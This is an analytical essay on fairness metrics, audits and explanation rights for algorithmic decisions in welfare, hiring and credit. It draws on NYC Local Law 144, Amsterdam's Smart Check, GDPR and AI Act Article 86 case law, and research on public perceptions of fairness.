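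The city's enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and reviewed companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. These breaches are unproven, but the comparison suggests that the department could have learned much more from the information it had. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which was published by a consultancy that carries out bias audits under the law.

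### Choosing what to measure

Developers have plenty of software for testing systems. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) counted 121 attempts to put ethical principles for AI into practice in 14 countries, including 28 software tools and 26 sets of guidelines, but only 10 training courses. They still attributed the failure to implement principles partly to a lack of effective tools and practical training. Developers also have to decide which fairness metric matters, even when a program can calculate a dozen of them almost at once.

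Amsterdam's developers were better placed than most because they could consult outside experts and give a moral reason for their metric. They still had to decide which groups to compare, and they overlooked parents. Unsupervised bias detection software can help with that decision by looking for groups that a system treats differently, without anyone having to name them first. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies such a tool.

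New York law prescribes the impact ratio instead of letting developers choose a metric, but auditors calculated it in different ways. The law defines the ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, so under that definition no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group.

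### Language models that screen applicants

Smart Check predicted a single outcome, and an investigator could later check whether the prediction was right. A recruiter who asks a general-purpose language model which of 50 applicants to interview has no agreed outcome to check the answer against. A good hire could be someone who stays for years, sells a lot or impresses the manager, and the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Without an agreed outcome, an auditor cannot count true and false positives, and so cannot calculate equalised odds or predictive parity.

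Auditors can compare selection rates across groups, or vary one detail of an application at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their 2026 audit of language models. These methods don't require a definition of a good employee, but they also don't measure how well a model chooses employees, so a model that picked people at random would pass.

The four-fifths rule might not detect a preference as small as the 3.7 percentage points found in one model's loan decisions. If a hiring model advanced 50 per cent of one group and 53.7 per cent of another, the impact ratio would be 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. If it advanced 10 and 13.7 per cent, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.73, below the threshold. Whether an audit flags the gap therefore depends partly on how selective the employer is.

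Employers can also give the same language model different instructions. These may change which candidates it favours, so an audit of one employer's version may not apply to another's. New York's law may not cover some uses. It applies to simplified outputs such as scores, tags and rankings. A written summary of a CV is arguably none of these, although it could influence a recruiter just as much.

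### What the measurements exposed

Critics such as Green and Narayanan, who prefer to judge the institution rather than the statistic, could cite Smart Check as support, because the city spent years on a metric while the Participation Council was asking whether it should build the system at all. But the metric also helped the city find the first model's bias against migrants before the model had affected anybody, and the results after the pilot gave the alderman a reason to stop. Rotterdam did not measure its system's bias, so people had to wait until journalists did.

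Published figures can be useful even when they are incomplete. One New York employer removed its audit from its website, but a copy that others had archived showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Those ratios do not prove discrimination, but they give a rejected applicant or a regulator something specific to ask about.

Smart Check's developers also tested the caseworkers by the same metric, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The city learned from this that its staff wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening those applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out to the journalists that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

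## Transparency duties in practice

The cleaner's letter said only that her claim needed further checks. In the European Union, she could ask for more information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The cleaner could use it to find the out-of-date employment record and then demand a correction, but she would first have to guess that a record was the problem. The office would then have a month to reply, or three if the request was complex, and she was without money for only six weeks.

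Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains how the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened this category in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by ruling that a score can itself count as the decision if it plays a determining role in what happens next.

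The welfare office's flag might qualify, because staff withhold payment from whoever scores highest. It probably wouldn't if a caseworker seriously assessed each flagged file first. AlgoSoc cites fraud detection as an example that usually falls outside the rule, because officials investigate the people the algorithm picks out. An authority that adds the human judgement many people want may therefore no longer have to explain its algorithm under the GDPR.

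### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law by giving CK too little information. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more.

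CK sued again, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

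The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, because they cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied, and must let the person understand which of their data it used. The organisation must provide this explanation even when the process is complex.

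The law requires the information to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Such an explanation could be true and still leave out the office's mistake in the cleaner's case. But the office would also have to make clear which data it had used, so she could then ask for the employment record and see the mistake.

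The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, though protecting a secret cannot justify withholding all information.

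Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory because it excludes in-depth technical disclosure and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The criticism is strongest on verification. CK could have used the expert's list to check the agency's account, but with a plain summary she must trust the agency or go back to an authority or court. However, few people could use a formula without help, and a company could easily meet a duty to publish one without helping its customers understand the decision. The delay is harder to defend than the limits on disclosure, since more than five years after the Austrian ruling, judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her about a €10 contract.

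### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says the European consumer organisation campaigned for this right because people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons.

The text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets several conditions:

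- The organisation using the system must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 leaves it out.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

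She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose file a caseworker reviewed after the model flagged it.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. The blog post *Right to explanation* finds no significant difference in scope between the two rights, while *Déjà vu?* concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection. The second view is more convincing for welfare checks, in which a model often selects people to investigate and an official decides what to do. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant may first have to work out whether the decision about her was automated enough for the GDPR's right to apply.

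AlgoSoc warns of another gap. A system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. An office could be tempted to describe its fraud model this way. But the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and a model that predicts whether an applicant's claim is reliable almost certainly does.

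Enforcement is weaker. A person who receives no explanation can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to obtain an explanation for her. The deadline for appointing supervisors was August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which contact point they had chosen. Dirutigliano and Baldini's *The Right to Explanation* (2025), which shares its title with Vredenburgh's article, also identifies enforceability and accountability as structural weaknesses of Article 86.

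### A right that has started without its supports

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), told consumers that the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act would apply from 2 August 2026. A month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86.

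The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but several rules that would make it useful are not.

| Rule for systems listed in Annex III | Applies from |
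|---|---|
| A person can request an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation, logs and instructions for use (Articles 11 to 13) | 2 December 2027 |
| Organisations must tell people that they are using such a system to make or assist decisions about them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

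(The later date of August 2028 concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 86 does not cover.)

The AI Act may therefore give the cleaner a right to ask about a system without requiring anyone to tell her it exists. The office could also argue that no system is legally high-risk until the criteria apply. She could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

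The office has a better argument in Article 111. Under that article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems put into service before the postponed date of December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every such system in use in 2026 for now, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

A court might read this exemption more narrowly. The amendment's preamble presents it mainly as a way to let providers keep selling unchanged products without new certification, which has little to do with explaining a decision to an applicant. But the article refers to the whole regulation and to all operators, including organisations that only use a system. The cleaner would be unwise to rely on Article 86 until a court or the Commission clarifies the exemption's scope.

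### What the Dutch register records

Individual rights help people who already know there is something to ask about. Others could find out from an algorithm register, which anyone can read without making a request. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, though authorities initially had no legal duty to publish in it. Its template covers a system's purpose, legal basis, data sources, supplier and technical method, how staff are involved, and how the authority manages risks.

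The register was far from complete in its first years. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems that 70 central government organisations had told it about were in the register. The total included experiments, and some systems may have had little effect on citizens, so the figure does not show how many important systems were missing. Still, a person who found no entry for an authority could not conclude that it used no AI. The auditors also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using, so they had no assessment results to publish for those systems.

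Little is known about how often affected people use the register. Readers of its entry on Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, also needed other sources. The journalists' tests made the error rates public, and the Participation Council had objected to the project before the national register existed.

An entry like Amsterdam's describes a procedure, but someone who has lost six weeks' income would also want to know how it affects people.

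| What a register typically records | What an affected person would also need |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose and legal basis | How many people it flags, and how many of them did nothing wrong |
| The categories of data it uses | Whether the data about her are correct and how old they are |
| That an employee reviews the result | How often employees overrule it |
| How the authority manages risks | How long payments stop, and how many complaints succeed |

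Authorities could publish most of the figures in the right-hand column without revealing anyone's data. Figures on successful complaints would especially help applicants decide whether to complain. But the cleaner could not learn from published figures whether her own record was wrong, so a register cannot replace an individual explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her credit, it must give the reasons or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender may not simply say that she failed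 to reach the required score.

The official commentary on the regulation, however, accepts reasons with fairly little detail. It says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at her address long enough. If the age of her car counted against her in a model, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what this has to do with repaying a loan, but does not have to justify using it.

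The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons in a points system. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| | Payment history | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average for people who just passed | 45 (15 more than hers) | 20 (10 more) |
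| Average for all applicants | 42 (12 more) | 28 (18 more) |

Her main problem is payment history under the first method and income under the second. Both answers are accurate, but they might lead her to take different steps before applying again. Complex models make the choice harder, because feature attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently.

In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the official sample form if it did not reflect the real reason for their decision. For example, if a lender cut somebody's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the kind of business. The warning suggests the bureau saw a risk of generic notices, but it does not show how common they were.

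A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful to applicants. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Under a similar rule, the welfare office would have had to direct the cleaner to her employment record in its first letter.

### What each recipient can do

| Duty | Who receives the information | What they can do with it | Main purpose |
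|---|---|---|---|
| Access to personal data (GDPR) | Anyone who asks about their own data | Find and correct a false record | Self-advocacy |
| Logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | The person affected, if she asks | Contest the result | Self-advocacy |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The person affected, if she asks | Learn what part the system played, and decide whether to appeal | Self-advocacy and legitimacy |
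| Dutch register | Anyone who looks | Question the policy or request further documents | Legitimacy and, in part, design publicity |
| US credit notice | Refused applicants, sometimes only on request | Dispute a report, apply differently or suspect discrimination | Self-advocacy |

These duties mostly serve people who want to defend themselves, and most apply only if the person asks. None requires the institution to explain to the applicant why its rule is morally justified.

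### Secrets, cheating and auditors

Organizations have good reasons not to publish everything. A company that reveals its full method may lose its investment to a competitor. The expert's list in CK's case would have included other people's credit scores. A welfare office that published its exact scoring rules might help dishonest applicants avoid checks.

These reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than others. Telling the cleaner which employment record the office used reveals no trade secret and would not help anyone cheat. Publishing a city's overall error rate is similarly harmless. Disclosing exact weights and thresholds carries the most risk, especially where applicants can easily change the inputs without changing their real circumstances.

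*The Right to Explanation* describes three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguishes. Some systems are opaque because companies keep them secret, some because most people lack the technical training to follow them, and some because they are too complex for anybody to follow. Publishing the code removes only the first obstacle. A trained auditor can overcome the second, and can test a system's results even when nobody fully understands how it works.

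The amended AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. It also permits organisations, subject to safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. That could help auditors compare error rates between groups, although the Act does not require organisations outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. Documentation will remain limited until the duties to produce it apply.

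One drawback of confidential audits is that the public has to trust that the auditor asked the right questions and that somebody acted on the answers. Amsterdam found a reasonable compromise by running the journalists' tests on its own computers and releasing only the totals, which let readers judge the results without seeing any applicant's file.

An auditor is also better placed than an applicant to notice that a model has flagged hundreds of people because of outdated records, and can press the office to correct them all. But that may take months, and the cleaner needs to know about her own record before the rent is due. No confidentiality rule prevents the office from including it in the letter.

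## Whether perceptions should set the standard

Suppose the welfare office adjusts its model until honest people in groups A and B are equally likely to be flagged. A survey then finds that most residents would prefer it to flag the same share of each group. This finding counts against the office's choice only if residents' opinions should carry some weight in deciding what is fair, and researchers disagree about how much.

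### Letting the people affected decide

Srivastava and colleagues, whose participants mostly favoured demographic parity, argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the setting concerned, because predictions affect people's lives. They also point out that no simple, widely accepted principle settles which definition to use. Somebody has to choose a metric, and engineers' training gives them no special insight into what is fair.

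The argument for letting perceptions set the standard is strongest where the people affected know something others don't. The cleaner knows better than any auditor what six weeks without income did to her and whether the investigator's question humiliated her. An office can hardly be treating people respectfully if nearly everyone it deals with feels degraded.

The argument is weaker for choosing a metric. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right. A survey can show that people favour demographic parity, but not that the office ought to follow that preference.

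A majority can also overlook something important. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) estimated how much weight the public gave to six group metrics when judging a kidney placement model. Equal accuracy got the most weight, while calibration got almost none for age or gender. If these weights set the standard, the model could count as fair even if the same score meant different things for older and younger patients, which would give doctors who had to act on the scores good reason to object.

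Even if the people affected should set the standard, most surveys have asked people with nothing at stake. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) notes that earlier studies of fairness metrics covered single countries, especially the United States, and at most a few hundred people. Starke and colleagues' review of 58 studies, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), found that the evidence came almost exclusively from Western democracies.

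Saxena and colleagues give public attitudes a smaller role, calling them "a useful and important input" to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. This avoids treating the majority's view as morally authoritative, but it also means that technologists and ethicists would discuss the cleaner's opinions without her.

### Choosing a criterion in public

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that the people an algorithm affects should help choose its fairness metric. Wong sees this choice as primarily political and secondarily technical, because different metrics serve different interests, such as those of judges and defendants in the COMPAS dispute. The impossibility theorems mean that officials usually cannot satisfy everybody, so any choice favours some people over others. Wong then appeals to the all-affected principle, the democratic ideal that people whom a decision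 significantly affects should have a say in it, directly or indirectly.

Wong assumes that the competing criteria are all morally defensible, so the argument doesn't justify letting residents choose a model that targets a minority they dislike.

The procedure comes from Daniels and Sabin's work on health care, where authorities must refuse some treatments although patients reasonably disagree about which ones. In the welfare office, it would require officials to publish their metric and their reasons for choosing it, justify the choice to the people it affects, and reconsider it when someone brings new evidence or arguments. A regulator would enforce these requirements. Wong adds that the choice is illegitimate unless the office says in plain language which groups gain and which lose.

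Daniels and Sabin wanted officials to give reasons that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant, but critics objected that they never defined fair-mindedness. Wong prefers Badano's version, under which officials look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Suppose the office is deciding whether to pay applicants while it checks their claims. If it doesn't pay, the cleaner has no income for six weeks, whereas if it does, it may fail to recover some money, which costs each taxpayer very little. Her complaint is much stronger, so the office should pay.

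This test is less useful for choosing a metric. An honest person in group A and an honest person in group B each lose six weeks' income if the model flags them, so their complaints are equally strong, and the test does not settle whose risk the office should reduce. Wong accepts that the test alone is not enough to decide between competing claims.

Wong also distinguishes exchanging reasons from counting votes, and criticises Grgić-Hlača and colleagues for letting crowd workers vote on which inputs a model may use. If group B outnumbered group A, its members could vote to leave the false positive rates at 20 and 5 per cent without giving people in A a reason, which a discussion would require them to do. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) similarly bases algorithmic accountability on the democratic ideal of public reason.

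A fair discussion can still reach an unjust result, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Residents may reasonably decide how to share the risk of needless checks, but they cannot override the cleaner's legal right to her money. Wong also acknowledges that formal argument can exclude people who express themselves in other ways, and leaves open whether non-citizens should take part. People can also be heard without having power over the decision, as when Amsterdam continued with Smart Check against its Participation Council's advice.

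### Opinions as evidence

A more sceptical view is that people's perceptions are at most evidence about fairness. Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people judge a system against their own, often mistaken, picture of how it works, and may rely on rules of thumb. People also tend to rate a decision as fairer when it went their way, and a majority may be prejudiced.

People can also get used to injustice. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 29 financially stressed users of instant loan apps in India. Those with few alternatives often accepted intrusive data collection and opaque decisions. If acceptance set the standard, an app could count as fairer simply because its borrowers had fewer alternatives.

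The value of opinions as evidence depends on how people form them. Suppose a question has a right answer, and 101 people judge it independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 45 per cent, that figure drops to 16 per cent. The mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. Asking more people helps only if they are reasonably well informed and don't all share the same mistake, for instance because they read the same misleading news story.

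The sceptical view is also dangerous, because officials can use it to dismiss any complaint as ignorance. They have less excuse when a complaint is specific. If the cleaner says her employment record is wrong, for example, the office can check it.

Philosophers who defend metrics also rely on judgements about cases. Hedden's coin argument works only if readers agree that its algorithm is plainly fair. But philosophers who publish such judgements have to face objections to them, which survey participants seldom do.

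### Judgement after learning and argument

Residents could face objections too. Before choosing, they could learn how many honest people each metric would leave waiting, and hear from someone who would lose under their preferred option. Their choice after that has a better claim to guide the office than their first reaction. One of Srivastava and colleagues' participants had started to think about the problem at about the time the experiment ended. The participant asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" and wrote that the choice had been harder than expected.

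The designers of such a process can also push people towards an answer. Kandul and colleagues changed which metrics students chose by first asking them about benefit and deservingness, but the guided choices were statistically hard to distinguish from random ones. The researchers consider their guidance beneficial but warn that others could use similar methods to manipulate people.

*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a system that guides people towards demographic parity, and says that the metric should come from a consensus in society. This approach is reasonable for training staff in a rule the public has already chosen, but it would be circular to use the same system to find out which rule the public wants.

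The welfare office could test whether guides steer residents' answers by asking a supporter of calibration and a supporter of equal error rates to write one each. It would then give each guide to a random half of a group of residents. If 70 per cent of one half and 30 per cent of the other chose equal error rates, the 40-point gap would show how much the answer depended on the guide. If the two halves gave similar answers, and did so again a month later, the office could be more confident that the guides had informed residents rather than steered them.

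A consultation that asks residents to choose a fairness metric should test what they have learned about the options. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) introduces a measure of whether lay people understand demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. A resident who understands a metric should be able to apply it to new figures and give the best objection to her own choice. She should also be free to reject every option, including the use of a model.

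Learning about fairness metrics may not bring agreement. *EARN Fairness* (2024) found no consensus in the personal preferences of 18 stakeholders after researchers explained the metrics to them. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose a measure of consistency between individuals, while equal opportunity and equalised odds got one each. The stakeholders then had to negotiate. Hearing other views may also be useful because about 65 per cent of Kandul and colleagues' unguided students expected their own choice to be the most popular.

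### Checking the measures

An apparent conflict between a metric and public opinion may also come from measuring one of them badly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that fairness is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions that may be false. A system can therefore meet the chosen criteria and still produce unfair results, contrary to the view that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as dominant in machine learning.

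Britain's Universal Credit system measured income over a rolling month. If an employer paid a worker £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could treat the £2,000 as one month's wages and reduce the worker's benefit.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the model was unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table shows how their tests apply to equal false positive rates at the welfare office and to the questionnaire that Rasel and colleagues propose.

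| Test | Equal false positive rates | The 2025 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: would a repeat give the same result? | Chance moves the rates in small groups | Nobody has reported asking the same people twice |
| Face validity: do the results look plausible? | Yes, because a wrongly flagged person has an obvious complaint | Probably, because it asks directly whether something is fair |
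| Content validity: does it cover the whole concept? | It leaves out the home visit and the letter | It asks about explanations but hardly about respect or being heard |
| Convergent validity: does it agree with established measures? | Compare it with an independent review of files | Compare it with Colquitt's questionnaire |
| Discriminant validity: does it avoid picking up something else? | No, it also reflects the mix of risks in each group | Some questions mix fairness with annoyance |
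| Predictive validity: does it predict related facts? | Check it against successful complaints | Check it against complaints to the company |
| Hypothesis validity: does it support well-founded expectations? | Correcting old records should lower the rates | Ratings should fall if prices differ for no reason |
| Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? | Officials may add easy cases to lower a rate | A company may cite approval from people with no alternative |

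Small samples are a serious problem for the metric. Group A has 50 sound applications, so if its true false positive rate is 20 per cent, the rates measured in repeated audits of the same model would typically differ from the true rate by about 6 percentage points through chance. For generative AI, results also vary with the wording of the prompt, as *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes.

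Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, even though they would all share the same flaw. Similarly, two audits of the welfare model could agree because both relied on the same investigators' judgement of which applications were faulty.

The metric's content validity depends on what the office claims to measure. Equal false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness as a whole, but a fairly good measure of whether honest people in each group run the same risk of a needless check. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes like the one over COMPAS are about different understandings of fairness, and therefore about values. No validity test can settle disputes about values. Jacobs and Wallach also worry that describing such disputes mathematically hides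 the choice from the people it affects.

Rasel and colleagues' questionnaire addresses a real gap. They wrote it for Bangladesh, in Bangla and English, and it covers everyday situations such as ride-sharing prices and beauty filters. But they tested it on only eight to ten people and report no results on reliability or validity. They present preliminary findings in their conclusion, although they say elsewhere that they are still collecting data.

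Some of the questions are also loaded. One scenario describes a passenger who "surprisingly" sees a fare of 320 taka while a friend sees 250 for the same trip. After asking whether this is fair, the questionnaire asks, "Why do you think this is unfair?" and offers four reasons why it is unfair and one option for people who think it is fair. Another question, about higher fares in the rain, has a scale from "not bothered" to "very unfair", so somebody who is annoyed by the fare but thinks it is fair cannot answer accurately. Neutral wording and separate questions about annoyance and fairness would fix these problems, but surveying more people would not.

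Random error in either measure also makes metrics and opinions look less closely related than they are. If researchers compared the two across many systems, they could expect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the questionnaire)

Reliability here runs from 0 (only random error) to 1 (no random error). If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, their correlation would be only about 0.65 even if the things they measure were perfectly related.

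### Requiring both tests

Lindermayr and colleagues propose that a fair system must pass two tests. Auditors must be able to verify its formal properties at every stage, and the people it makes decisions about must judge it fair. They reason that audits make a system accountable, while people's perceptions determine whether they trust and accept it. They don't specify how high people's fairness ratings must be or how to combine them.

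Those details can change the result. In the worked example, the office flags 56 of 200 applicants. If those 56 all rate the office 2 out of 7 for fairness and the other 144 rate it 6, the average is 4.9, which is above the midpoint. The office would meet a standard based on the average rating even though everyone it flagged thought it was unfair.

The researchers also want people's judgements to be "well-calibrated", which presumably means they should match what the system is really like. A perfectly calibrated judgement of false positive rates would only repeat the audit. The second test adds most on questions where the audit has nothing to measure, such as whether people are treated with respect or have a chance to be heard.

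Suppose the office passes its audit, with accurate records and a false positive rate of 5 per cent in both groups, but the applicants it flags still rate it 2 out of 7 on average. How the office should respond would depend on why they rated it so low.

| What applicants say | What the office could do |
|---|---|
| The check left me without money | Pay people during checks and see whether ratings rise |
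| The model picked me because of my ethnicity | Have an independent auditor explain the results, then ask again |
| The investigator asked who sleeps in my flat | Review the visits, which the audit did not cover |
| The city should not score people who need help | Put the policy to public debate |

A low rating should therefore start an investigation. If applicants are wrong about how the model uses ethnicity, changing the model won't help them. But if the visits are degrading, the system has a fault that measuring error rates would not have found.

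High ratings from applicants should count for less when the office fails the audit. The office could pay quickly, write friendly letters and earn good ratings from groups A and B while flagging honest people in A four times as often as honest people in B. Individual applicants cannot see that difference, so their approval does not excuse it.

The objection to scoring people at all may remain even after the office has corrected every misunderstanding and addressed every rude visit. The city council would then have to answer that objection in public and be willing to switch the model off.
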